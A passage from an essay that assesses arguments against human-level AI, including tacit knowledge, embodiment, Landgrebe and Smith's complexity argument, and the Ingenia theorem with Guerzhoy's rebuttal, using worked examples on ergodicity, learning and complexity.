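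Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described skills in a similar way in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A learner driver follows rules such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver just responds to the situation. They concluded that beginners need rules, but that experts are not simply applying those rules faster.

Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, turns tacit knowledge into an argument against human-level AI. He lists five kinds of it: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and our surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. As the publisher's announcement presents it, his argument is roughly this:

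1. A computer can use only what someone or something has encoded in a physical form that it can process.
2. Tacit knowledge can't be encoded in that way. We can't put it into words, and we don't know what to measure in the body to find it.
3. Human-level intelligence needs tacit knowledge.
4. So no computer can have human-level intelligence.

The second premise is the weak one, because "encode" can mean two things. A violinist can't encode her skill in the sense of writing down how she plays. But her brain and body must store it in some physical form, because she still has it the next morning. A machine needs only this second kind of encoding, which it can acquire without a description of the skill. Engineers can steer a robot through a task many times by remote control and record its camera images and motor movements. They then train a network to produce the same movements when it receives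 the same images, and let it practise.

Denning himself expects neural networks to develop a kind of tacit knowledge that people can't understand. "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs," he writes. But if machines can have tacit knowledge, knowledge doesn't have to be put into words before a machine can have it. His remaining claim, that a machine's tacit knowledge would differ from ours, concerns human-like intelligence. So does his remark that a robot violinist could not grasp how it feels to play beautifully, since the robot might still play well enough to fill a concert hall.

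### Robots that learn from examples and practice

Some robots have learned skills that nobody described to them. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported on Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly mainly by trial and error in a simulator. It won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. The following year, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played before. It beat all the beginners, about half of the intermediate players and none of the advanced ones.

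Other systems learn a range of tasks. OpenVLA, a robot-control model from 2024, learned from about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than a model with nearly eight times as many adjustable numbers. In late 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had robots practise jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. The company reported that practice more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

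None of these robots had anything like a person's range of physical skills, and practice alone can be a slow way to learn. Turing noticed this when he tried to teach a simple machine by reward and punishment. A pupil with no other source of information learns very little from each reward. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Demonstrations provide much more information, and simulators make practice easier, though Bakshi points out that skills learned in simulation transfer imperfectly to the real world. These are serious practical problems, but the results refute the claim that a machine can't acquire a skill unless someone can describe it.

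### Does intelligence need a body?

People who say that intelligence must be embodied may mean that it needs a body, that it needs to have had one, or only that it needs feedback from some environment. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI requires embodiment, but their definition allows the environment to be virtual, so a machine could meet their requirement without a physical body.

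Some of Tan and Jaiswal's arguments do concern the physical world. A robot can't plan a route through a building unless it considers the headroom and how much weight the floor will bear. This shows that a planner needs to know about bodies, but not that it must have one, since a dispatcher can route a lorry around low bridges from a desk. Tan and Jaiswal also argue that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat comes down to people having eaten similar bananas without harm. But the people who ate the bananas needn't be the ones who give the explanation, and most of us are happy to learn from others which mushrooms are poisonous. Tan and Jaiswal are more convincing when they say that a robot that coped with the real world for a long time would be the best demonstration of AGI, though this is a claim about what would persuade us.

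People who become completely paralysed can still think, which suggests that intelligence doesn't require the ability to move. But they grew up with bodies, and perhaps that was essential. Bakshi thinks it is for human concepts, citing research suggesting that we build abstract ideas from physical experience, such as understanding from grasping. Systems like OpenVLA develop in the opposite order, learning from words and pictures before they learn to control a body. Turing mentioned Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two, as evidence that education needs only some means of communication in both directions. Her case shows that a person can learn without sight or hearing, but she still had touch and a body.

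Even if humans need a history of bodily experience to become intelligent, a machine might need only the results of that experience. Engineers can copy a trained network into a second robot of the same design, which will then have the first robot's skills without having practised them. A brain emulation would likewise start with the abilities of somebody who had grown up with a body. One can still argue that a machine without the right past would not mean what we mean by "grasp", but that objection concerns symbol grounding rather than what the machine can do.

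A machine can easily get feedback without a body. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. American Scientist reports that it took nine hours to learn chess, twelve to learn the Japanese game shogi and thirteen days to learn Go. So if intelligence needs only feedback from an environment, machines can meet that need. If it needs a physical body, a purely digital mind is ruled out but a robot is not. Only a need for a living body or a human childhood would rule out both, and the evidence for either need is about how people came to think as they do.

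### Twenty-three constraints

Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, treats embodiment as one of 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Others include causal reasoning, cultural transmission and the ability to take part in institutions. Bakshi thinks it goes beyond the evidence to claim that general intelligence requires a body, and defends only the weaker claim that a body provides ways of thinking that no one could learn from language alone. Bakshi also concedes that human intelligence is the only general intelligence we know of, so it is hard to distinguish what any intelligence needs from what people happen to have.

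Bakshi adds to the older objections the thesis that the constraints are independent, so that progress on one doesn't bring progress on the others. If so, no single breakthrough could produce AGI. One of the paper's examples is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which the leading models scored low soon after one of them had done well on an earlier set. Newer models have done far better on ARC-AGI-2, so the example now gives the thesis little support. The philosophical argument for the thesis comes from Fodor, who held that the same high-level property can exist in many different physical forms. This explains why economics doesn't reduce to physics, but it also gives some reason to expect that a machine could have the properties on Bakshi's list.

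The constraints could also differ in kind and still have a common source. Children learn to walk, to work out what causes what and to follow the rules of a game, all with one brain and during one upbringing. Bakshi claims only that the route to AGI is longer than people who rely on bigger models expect, not that AGI is impossible.

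## Are minds too complex to model mathematically?

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that AGI is impossible. They define AGI as an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. They think that a computer can do only what mathematics can describe, and that no mathematics we could develop will describe human intelligence. Their core argument is unchanged in the 2025 edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and they defend it against recent objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

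### No model, no program

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. People are complex systems, and so are the natural and social surroundings in which they act.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than complicated. A computer chip has billions of parts, but they call it a logic system because its designers can predict what it will do from physics and logic. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features that their book ascribes to complex systems such as living things. A complex system's parts change over time, and so do the kinds of part it has. Different parts interact in different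 ways. Several physical forces act together. Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, and the boundary between it and its surroundings shifts. The system is chaotic, which means tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. Finally, it is non-ergodic, a term from statistics that matters most in the 2026 paper.

A model is adequate if engineers can use it to build something that meets their requirements, even if it is imperfect. Simon points out that there is no general formula for the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another, yet NASA's approximations were good enough to fetch samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away. But even NASA cannot predict the weather a month ahead, and Landgrebe and Smith think that a mind is harder to predict than the weather.

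Landgrebe and Smith deny that anybody will ever have an adequate model of the brain, though they accept that a computer might be able to run one. They are strict materialists, so they do not think a soul makes the difference, and unlike Penrose, they do not claim that the brain's physics is uncomputable.

### A gamble that most players lose

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The average will be close to 3.5 whether you throw one die a thousand times or a thousand dice once.

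Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. There are two ways to work out the growth per round:

- Average across players: (½ × 1.5) + (½ × 0.6) = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent
- One player over a long time: √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent

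Two rounds are enough to show how both can be true. A player who starts with £100 is equally likely to win twice and have £225, win and then lose and have £90, lose and then win and have £90, or lose twice and have £36. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. The gap widens as the game goes on:

| Rounds played | Average wealth | Wealth of the typical (median) player |
|---|---|---|
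| 0 | £100 | £100 |
| 2 | £110.25 | £90 |
| 10 | £163 | £59 |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 |

After a hundred rounds only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the high average. A prediction for any one player based on that average would nearly always be wrong. Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour is non-ergodic too, because what people do depends on their particular histories.

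However, the gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can have an excellent model, since a very simple one produced the figures in the table. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. They may be right, but then the obstacle to modelling is the lack of regularity, which is different from non-ergodicity. Suppose somebody picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it for ever. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. This process is non-ergodic, because the average across many games is 50 per cent heads, while each game settles at either 90 or 10 per cent. Yet after twenty tosses you would almost certainly know which coin you had, and could predict the rest about as well as anyone could.

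### When later data differ from the training data

The connection with AI is that a model learns from one collection of data and then has to work on another. In the simplest kind of training, an algorithm adjusts the model f to reduce its average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the examples i = 1 to n

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. With enough examples, this average is a good guide to future performance if later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before.

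Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings always produce data that differ from earlier data, so good results in training never guarantee good results later. Suppose a spam filter misjudges 1 per cent of the kinds of email it learned from and 40 per cent of any new kind. If half of next year's emails are of a new kind, its error rate will rise from 1 per cent to 20.5 per cent, and nobody could have learned this from the training data. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar reply to the universal approximation theorem, which assumes a fixed function for the network to approximate, because they think human behaviour may not provide one.

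Landgrebe and Smith are right that a program isn't guaranteed to work on new kinds of input, but it may still work. A spam filter's error on new kinds of email might be 40 per cent or 2 per cent, depending on what it has learned about spam. To show that human-level AI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every possible program must have too large an error, and they do not.

Their reasoning may also rule out human intelligence, because people too learn from a past that differs from the future. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds, for example, has no guarantee of driving well in Lisbon. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which they call intelligence. But as materialists they must think that some physical mechanism in the brain makes this possible. If so, a physical system can cope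 with unpredictable surroundings, and the argument has to depend on a difference between brains and computers.

They argue that brains differ from computers because brains are complex systems and computers are logic systems. It is not obvious why this difference should favour the brain. Simon points out that a hurricane is also complex and chaotic, and it does not last long. A creature has to control its internal processes to survive, and he thinks computation is one of the best explanations we have of how brains do this.

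### Three answers to the simulation argument

According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain of any complexity. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers.

They say the principle is a conjecture, and that physics has only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or idealised situations. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the principle as proven. But if the principle is unproven, it is still possible that a brain can be simulated.

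They also say that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, which nobody could obtain for a brain. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. This is their best answer, and they could have strengthened it by noting that quantum theory forbids exact copying of an unknown quantum state. The argument probably rules out copying a living person particle by particle, but it leaves open whether a coarser model would do. It also applies only to programs derived from measurements of a brain. A program with human abilities might exist even if nobody could derive it that way, and engineers might find it by training. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that their view is compatible with "in-principle simulability".

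Their remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events and would not predict an open environment. That is true, but the brain cannot predict an open environment either, and nobody requires a nurse to predict everything that happens on her ward. If a simulated nurse received the same sights and sounds as a real one and could act on them, she would have the same chance of noticing that a patient was getting worse.

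### Do people cope?

Simon rebuilds the case against computers as two arguments, in his own wording. He calls the first the coping argument:

1. There are complex systems that no computer model can adequately capture.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope only if we adequately model some of these systems.
4. So our brains are not computers.

He grants for the sake of argument that such systems exist, and then asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as we would with adequate models of the weather, the markets and one another, then we don't cope. We can't tell whether it will rain on our street at three o'clock a month from today, so we pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most people who invest in shares fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If "cope" means only that we get by with rules of thumb, then we do cope, but the third premise fails, because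 a computer can use rules of thumb too.

Landgrebe and Smith agreed the argument was flawed but said it was Simon's, not theirs. The dilemma still matters to them, because they judge a machine by whether it can cope with the world about as well as people do, which is much easier than mastering every complex system around it.

Muddling through is easier partly because people keep checking what is happening. Rapaport quotes a passage from Landgrebe and Smith's book, which says that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is a problem for long forecasts. If an error of one millimetre doubles every second, it will be about a metre after ten seconds and a kilometre after twenty. But a driver who checks the road every second and corrects the error each time keeps it within a couple of millimetres. Chaos makes driving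 with eyes shut hopeless for both people and machines, but a machine with a camera can also check the road and correct its errors.

### Copying one brain or making another

The second of Simon's reconstructions, the emulation argument, is about the brain and not its surroundings:

1. There are complex systems that no computer model can adequately capture.
2. Our brains are such systems.
3. If no model can adequately capture our brains, no computer can emulate them closely enough for whole brain emulation.
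4. If no computer can emulate them closely enough, our brains are not computers.
5. So our brains are not computers.

Simon again grants the first two premises for the sake of argument. He replies that "closely enough" might refer to one particular brain or to brains in general. Meteorologists cannot say far in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, perhaps no model could predict Simon's every choice when the options are finely balanced, but a simulation might still choose as a person would. If "closely enough" means predicting one person, the fourth premise fails, because a computer can have human-level intelligence without being anyone's exact double. If it means behaving as people in general do, the third premise fails.

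Suppose somebody copied your brain exactly. Chaos might still lead you and the copy to order different lunches, but that wouldn't make either of you less intelligent. Simon adds that artificial neural networks are just as hard to copy if you don't know the exact strengths of their connections, yet they run on computers.

Simon also considers a machine that behaves differently from people in general. He compares it to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. Musicians still made records with it, and those records were music. A sceptic would have to show that the missing timing was essential to making drumming musical. Likewise, a machine might be human-level without being human-like. Simon admits that the comparison does not prove such a machine is possible.

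Landgrebe and Smith could answer that engineers need a model of intelligence in general, which nobody has, before they can build an example of it. But engineers often build things first and explain them later. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of such engines. Language models are a more recent example.

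### Unknown methods and impossible ones

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that AGI is mathematically impossible, and they give the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. Rapaport objects that they never give a proof like Turing's. He thinks they have shown that no method known today can fully model a complex system, but to reach their conclusion they would have to show that no other method could. They also compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, but no known law rules out AGI the way well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

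In the University at Buffalo's article *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. "We are not holding our breath," he adds. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either. He also objects that the book relies on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who might have been wrong about the future of mathematics.

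Landgrebe and Smith believe that the human mind limits what we can model. They say we evolved to describe regular patterns, and complex systems behave irregularly. But intelligent behaviour cannot be completely irregular. A sensible answer to a question depends on what the question means, and someone whose answers followed no pattern at all would not seem intelligent.

Rapaport's other main objection is that a partial model may be enough. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, although no human driver has it. Rapaport thinks it would be enough if the cars had fewer serious accidents than we do. He adds that every model and every mind has to leave things out. A hot-air balloon pilot, for example, does not need to know where each atom of the air is, and the information would only get in the way.

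Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection. They say we have no idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence a parrot uses to find food in a new place. This is a stronger claim, and harder to defend now that they accept language models as partial models of language. Once partial models exist, the question is how good they can get, and they have not derived a limit below human ability.

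### What they said about conversation

Landgrebe and Smith first made their case about conversation, in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that a machine cannot have AGI unless it can converse as people do, which they considered impossible for three reasons. First, human dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. Second, it varies too much for anyone to collect enough training data. Third, people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so their words alone do not contain it.

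Part of their argument for the first obstacle is that dialogue lacks the Markov property. A process has this property if the probabilities of what happens next depend only on its present state, as in a game of snakes and ladders, where it does not matter how you reached your square. In dialogue, what someone says next may depend on a remark from an hour ago. But a language model can take the whole conversation into account, up to a maximum length.

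The lack of data has also turned out to be less serious than they expected. Nobody could record every possible conversation, but a learner doesn't need them all, just as a child can learn to add from a few hundred sums. How much data a learner needs depends on how much the examples have in common. People also often say in one place what they leave unsaid in another, so a model trained on a great deal of text may still learn it.

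In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith called these hurdles to convincing conversation "insurmountable". Six years later, GPT-4.5 succeeded at Turing's imitation game. Landgrebe and Smith still maintain that no chatbot can hold a conversation that meets a person's deeper needs. A few minutes of small talk doesn't cover the full range of human dialogue, but it is more than their three obstacles would have led anyone to expect.

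Their latest prediction is that machines will be unable to cope with text sequences that are not in their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. Most long sentences that people type to a chatbot have never been written before, and the proof that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture was also new. They could mean sequences that differ from the training material in some deeper way, but they would then have to specify how before anyone could test the prediction.

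### Uses that nobody can list

In 2022 Andrea Roli, a computer scientist, and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued for a more specific limit. They think that living things find new uses for what is around them, and that no algorithm can do this in general. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a pole, spear a fish. In evolution, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. The argument is roughly:

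1. The uses of a thing have no definite number and no natural order, and nobody can deduce a new use from the old ones.
2. So no algorithm can list them all in advance.
3. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that its makers have defined in advance.
4. So organisms can find uses that no algorithm could find.

In one of their examples, a robot has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. A person might see that the corners of the block would crack the shells. They think the robot could discover this only by luck unless its program already included the relevant properties of the block.

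The claim about listing is less damaging than it sounds. Any English description of a use is a finite string of letters and spaces. A very simple program can print all such strings in order of length, and would eventually print every description anyone could write, along with a vast amount of nonsense. The hard part is picking out the useful strings, and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman have not proved that no algorithm can do that as well as people. People cannot list every use of a screwdriver either. They need to think of one that works, and they sometimes fail.

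The third premise is also doubtful for machines that learn. If the robot has learned that heavy things hit hard, corners concentrate force and brittle shells crack, it does not need an entry for "engine block as coconut opener". These facts apply to objects that its makers never considered. Psychologists measure a similar ability by asking people for unusual uses of everyday things. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave this test to people and chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers were at least as good as theirs. Some of the chatbots' ideas may have come straight from their training data, and thinking of a use is easier than making it work. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a program can find only the uses somebody has listed for it.

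Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also argue that something is useful only to a being with goals. An organism has goals of its own because it has to keep itself alive, whereas a robot's goals come from the people who built it. They may be right that this is a deep difference between organisms and present machines, and a machine without needs might never be human-like. But a robot that works out how to open a coconut with an engine block has found a new use for the block, even if someone else gave it the goal of opening the coconut.

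## Do theorems about machine learning rule it out?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can write down an adequate model of the mind. Engineers might not need one if they could train a network on examples until it did what a mind does. But some people think theorems about learning from examples put human-level intelligence out of reach.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Learning from examples means using cases we have seen to predict cases we haven't. Suppose there are only two kinds of mushroom, red and brown, and a learner has found out that the red ones are poisonous. The brown ones may be safe or poisonous, so two possible worlds fit the evidence:

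| The learner's guess about brown mushrooms | World where they are safe | World where they are poisonous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Right | Wrong | ½ |
| Poisonous | Wrong | Right | ½ |

With one unseen kind of mushroom, every learner is right in half of the possible worlds, however it arrives at its guess. With two unseen kinds, there are four possible worlds. Any learner gets both kinds right in one world, one kind right in two worlds and neither right in the fourth, so the average is again a half. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning generalises this. If we average over every possible way of labelling the unseen cases and give each the same weight, all learners do equally well.

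The theorem applies to people too, since they are also learners and their average is also a half. It therefore can't show that machines will fall short of us.

It also has no bearing on how well anyone will do in a world with structure, because it gives every possible labelling equal weight. If mushrooms that grow together are usually alike, and the brown ones therefore have a 90 per cent chance of being poisonous too, the learner that guesses "poisonous" is right 90 per cent of the time. Equal weights amount to assuming that the world almost certainly has no such regularities. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰ possible descriptions, about a million, and so about 2^1,000,000 ways to label them all "safe" or "poisonous". Fewer than 2^1,000 of these labellings can be produced by a program shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly all of the average therefore comes from labellings that are close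 to random noise, which nobody could learn.

A learner needs an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. The theorem implies that no bias suits every possible world, but a machine only has to work in ours.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that building a human-like or human-level mind by machine learning is intractable. They grant that thinking is a kind of computation and that such a machine is possible in principle, but they quote Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They expect any system that engineers build in the next few decades to be at best a "decoy", which may seem human but fails under rigorous testing.

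They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this:

- *Given:* a way of sampling pairs of a situation and a behaviour, and a maximum program length K.
- *Find:* a program A, no longer than K, such that Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

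Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 50 of them, a program that picked at random would behave like a person 5 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to do better than that by at least ε(n).

This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. When n = 100, a margin of 1/n² is one in ten thousand, which is acceptable, but a margin of 1/2ⁿ is about one in 10³⁰, which is not. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues set this very low standard on purpose, reasoning that if meeting even this standard is intractable, making a convincing human-like machine from real, messy data must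 be harder.

### The proof

Their proof relies on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. This time the samples are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. We also get a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some fast program of length k or less always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance:** no program of length k or less is right with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

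The excess over a half in the second case is tiny. If n is 10,000 and δ is ½, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that finding out which case we are in is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would give us fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. "Fast" here means that the time needed grows like n² or n³, for example, and not like 2ⁿ. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

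Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and run the method on the samples.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "Perfect". Otherwise, answer "Chance".
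5. This is a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and there isn't one. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

The fourth step works because the two cases produce clearly different scores. If the method finds a program that is right 55 per cent of the time, that program will get about 5,500 of 10,000 fresh samples right, whereas one that can only guess will get about 5,000, give or take a hundred. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem.

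### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy finds the mistake in the second step. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof runs it on pairs of x and y that may have nothing to do with people. The method might fail on those pairs and still work on human data.

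The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy replies that the problem is then misnamed, because it is just the general problem of learning from examples. Computer scientists have recognised since the 1980s that no method can learn all such distributions. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to have the regular structure of natural images.

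Guerzhoy applies the same proof to other tasks to show that something must be wrong with it. The proof uses no facts about people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and conclude that no one can train a network to label them. Engineers successfully trained one in 2012. To rule out the possibility that they were lucky with an intractable problem, he adds the task of sorting digital pictures by whether the average brightness of their dots, on a scale from 0 to 255, is above or below 128. The same proof would imply that this is intractable to learn, although calculating the average takes only addition and division.

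Human behaviour provides another counterexample. There are more than 10¹⁷ ways to type twelve characters, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so a program that typed at random would almost never seem human. A program that always typed "I don't know" would do far better, because a person might give that answer to most questions. It would satisfy the formal condition for AI-by-Learning without learning anything. Van Rooij and colleagues meant their low standard to make the result stronger, but if a program can meet it this easily for real human behaviour, the theorem can't show that human behaviour is intractable to learn.

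### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one that somebody might make about SAT, the problem of whether any combination of "true" and "false" for the simple statements in a formula makes the whole formula true. SAT is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every formula. But some formulas are just lists of conditions with at most two options each:

- A is true or B is true.
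- A is false or B is true.
- B is false or C is true.

If B were false, the first condition would require A to be true and the second would require it to be false. So B must be true, and then the third condition makes C true. We can settle any list like this, which computer scientists call 2-SAT, quickly by following such chains, even if it contains thousands of statements. So a proof that SAT is NP-hard doesn't show that a particular formula is hard. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues show at most that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. They don't show that human behaviour is one of those distributions.

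The difficult distributions in Hirahara's proof are also peculiar. In the "Perfect" case, the program that predicts y adds up certain bits of x and answers 1 if the total is odd. Hirahara remarks that Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, easily finds some rule that fits the data. It is hard to tell whether a very short program can implement the rule. But n bits can record which bits of x to add, so a program only slightly longer than the description of one situation could make the predictions. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr Ingenia to buy more memory, and in these cases a little more memory would solve the problem.

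Cryptography provides other examples that should stay hard to learn however long the program is, if the usual assumptions about secure codes are correct. So some things are probably impossible to learn efficiently from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues needed to prove that human behaviour is one of them.

They do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Guerzhoy does discuss a possible defence that van Rooij had suggested on social media, which is that the proof considers only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. He answers that these still include many that aren't human-like, such as distributions in which most sentences are ungrammatical. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they claim, also treats the proof as flawed and cites Guerzhoy.

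### What a better proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks someone could in principle try to repair the proof. They would need either to define human-like behaviour mathematically, since nobody can prove a theorem about a distribution described only in words, or to prove that human behaviour is close enough to arbitrary for the original argument to work. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is tractable to learn.

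Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that nobody could learn from data. People can follow algorithms, including ones for encrypting messages. Suppose a spy shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by its own random amount, taken from a secret list. The word "cat" is equally likely to become any of 17,576 three-letter strings, and no learner can predict which without the list. But no person could either, so the example is not evidence about human ability. The task would be much easier if the data included the list and the spy's working, and a learner's training data might include instructions for many of the algorithms that people follow. Guerzhoy therefore thinks a repaired proof would have to identify behaviour that is both impossible to learn efficiently and worth learning.

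A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning system's design. Convolutional networks, for example, check for the same small patterns all over a picture, which suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in them. Some other design may suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find such a design, but nobody has proved that none exists.

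Children learn to behave like people after seeing only a small sample of what people do. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then some computation can do this in under twenty years. They could reply that a child starts with a human brain, and that finding such a good starting point is the intractable part. That might be true, although evolution found one. Showing that it is intractable would need a different proof.

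### Routes the theorem leaves open

Even a successful repair would apply only to machines that learn from samples of human behaviour. Engineers who emulated a brain would work from measurements of its cells instead, and AlphaZero learned chess without any human games.

The formal condition also measures how closely a program resembles people, not how well it performs. A chess program that always found a winning move that no person would consider would count as a failure. If the theorem did apply to real human behaviour, it would therefore count against human-like machines much more directly than against human-level ones. To extend the theorem to human-level intelligence, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that a machine can match our abilities only by imitating what we do.

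They do extend it to particular abilities, such as language and reasoning. They argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make all the pieces and put them together would be a fast way to make the whole. The argument is valid, but it depends on the claim that making the whole is intractable.

### Is generality relative to the tasks?

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learning algorithm's success depends on which problems it faces. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that whether a system is an AGI also depends on the problems it faces. On this view, the claim that a system is an AGI is neither true nor false until we specify a family of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use.

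Majumdar then defines AGI by nine axioms. Five core axioms require the system to be competent across the tasks, to master a new one after limited practice, to do better on new tasks because of experience with earlier ones, to combine its skills, and to cope with small changes. The other four require it to pursue goals it is given, make good use of tools, judge accurately how likely it is to succeed, and keep within set constraints. The first axiom, breadth, looks like this:

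Pr[score on a random task ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the passing score θ is 0.7 and the permitted failure rate δ is 10 per cent. A system scores 0.9 at translation and 0.3 at chess. If 95 per cent of the tasks are translation, it passes 95 per cent of the time and satisfies the axiom. If only 80 per cent are translation, the same system fails the axiom. Majumdar's main theorem generalises this example, and its proof relies on little more than the fact that a system can be better at one task than another.

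Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof requires a change bigger than the permitted failure rate. If a system never fails on the present mix and is allowed to fail 10 per cent of the time, we would have to replace more than a tenth of the tasks with ones it can't do before it stopped being an AGI. A further theorem uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can correctly certify every AGI. This limits our ability to check whether a system is an AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

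This kind of relativity affects human-level intelligence less. By Majumdar's own proof, a system's lowest possible average over any mix of a finite set of tasks is its score on its worst task. The lowest average for the system in the example is 0.3, when every task is chess. A system that reaches the passing score on every task therefore has the required breadth under every mix. A human-level machine has to match people on each task they can do, so it doesn't matter how often each one comes up.

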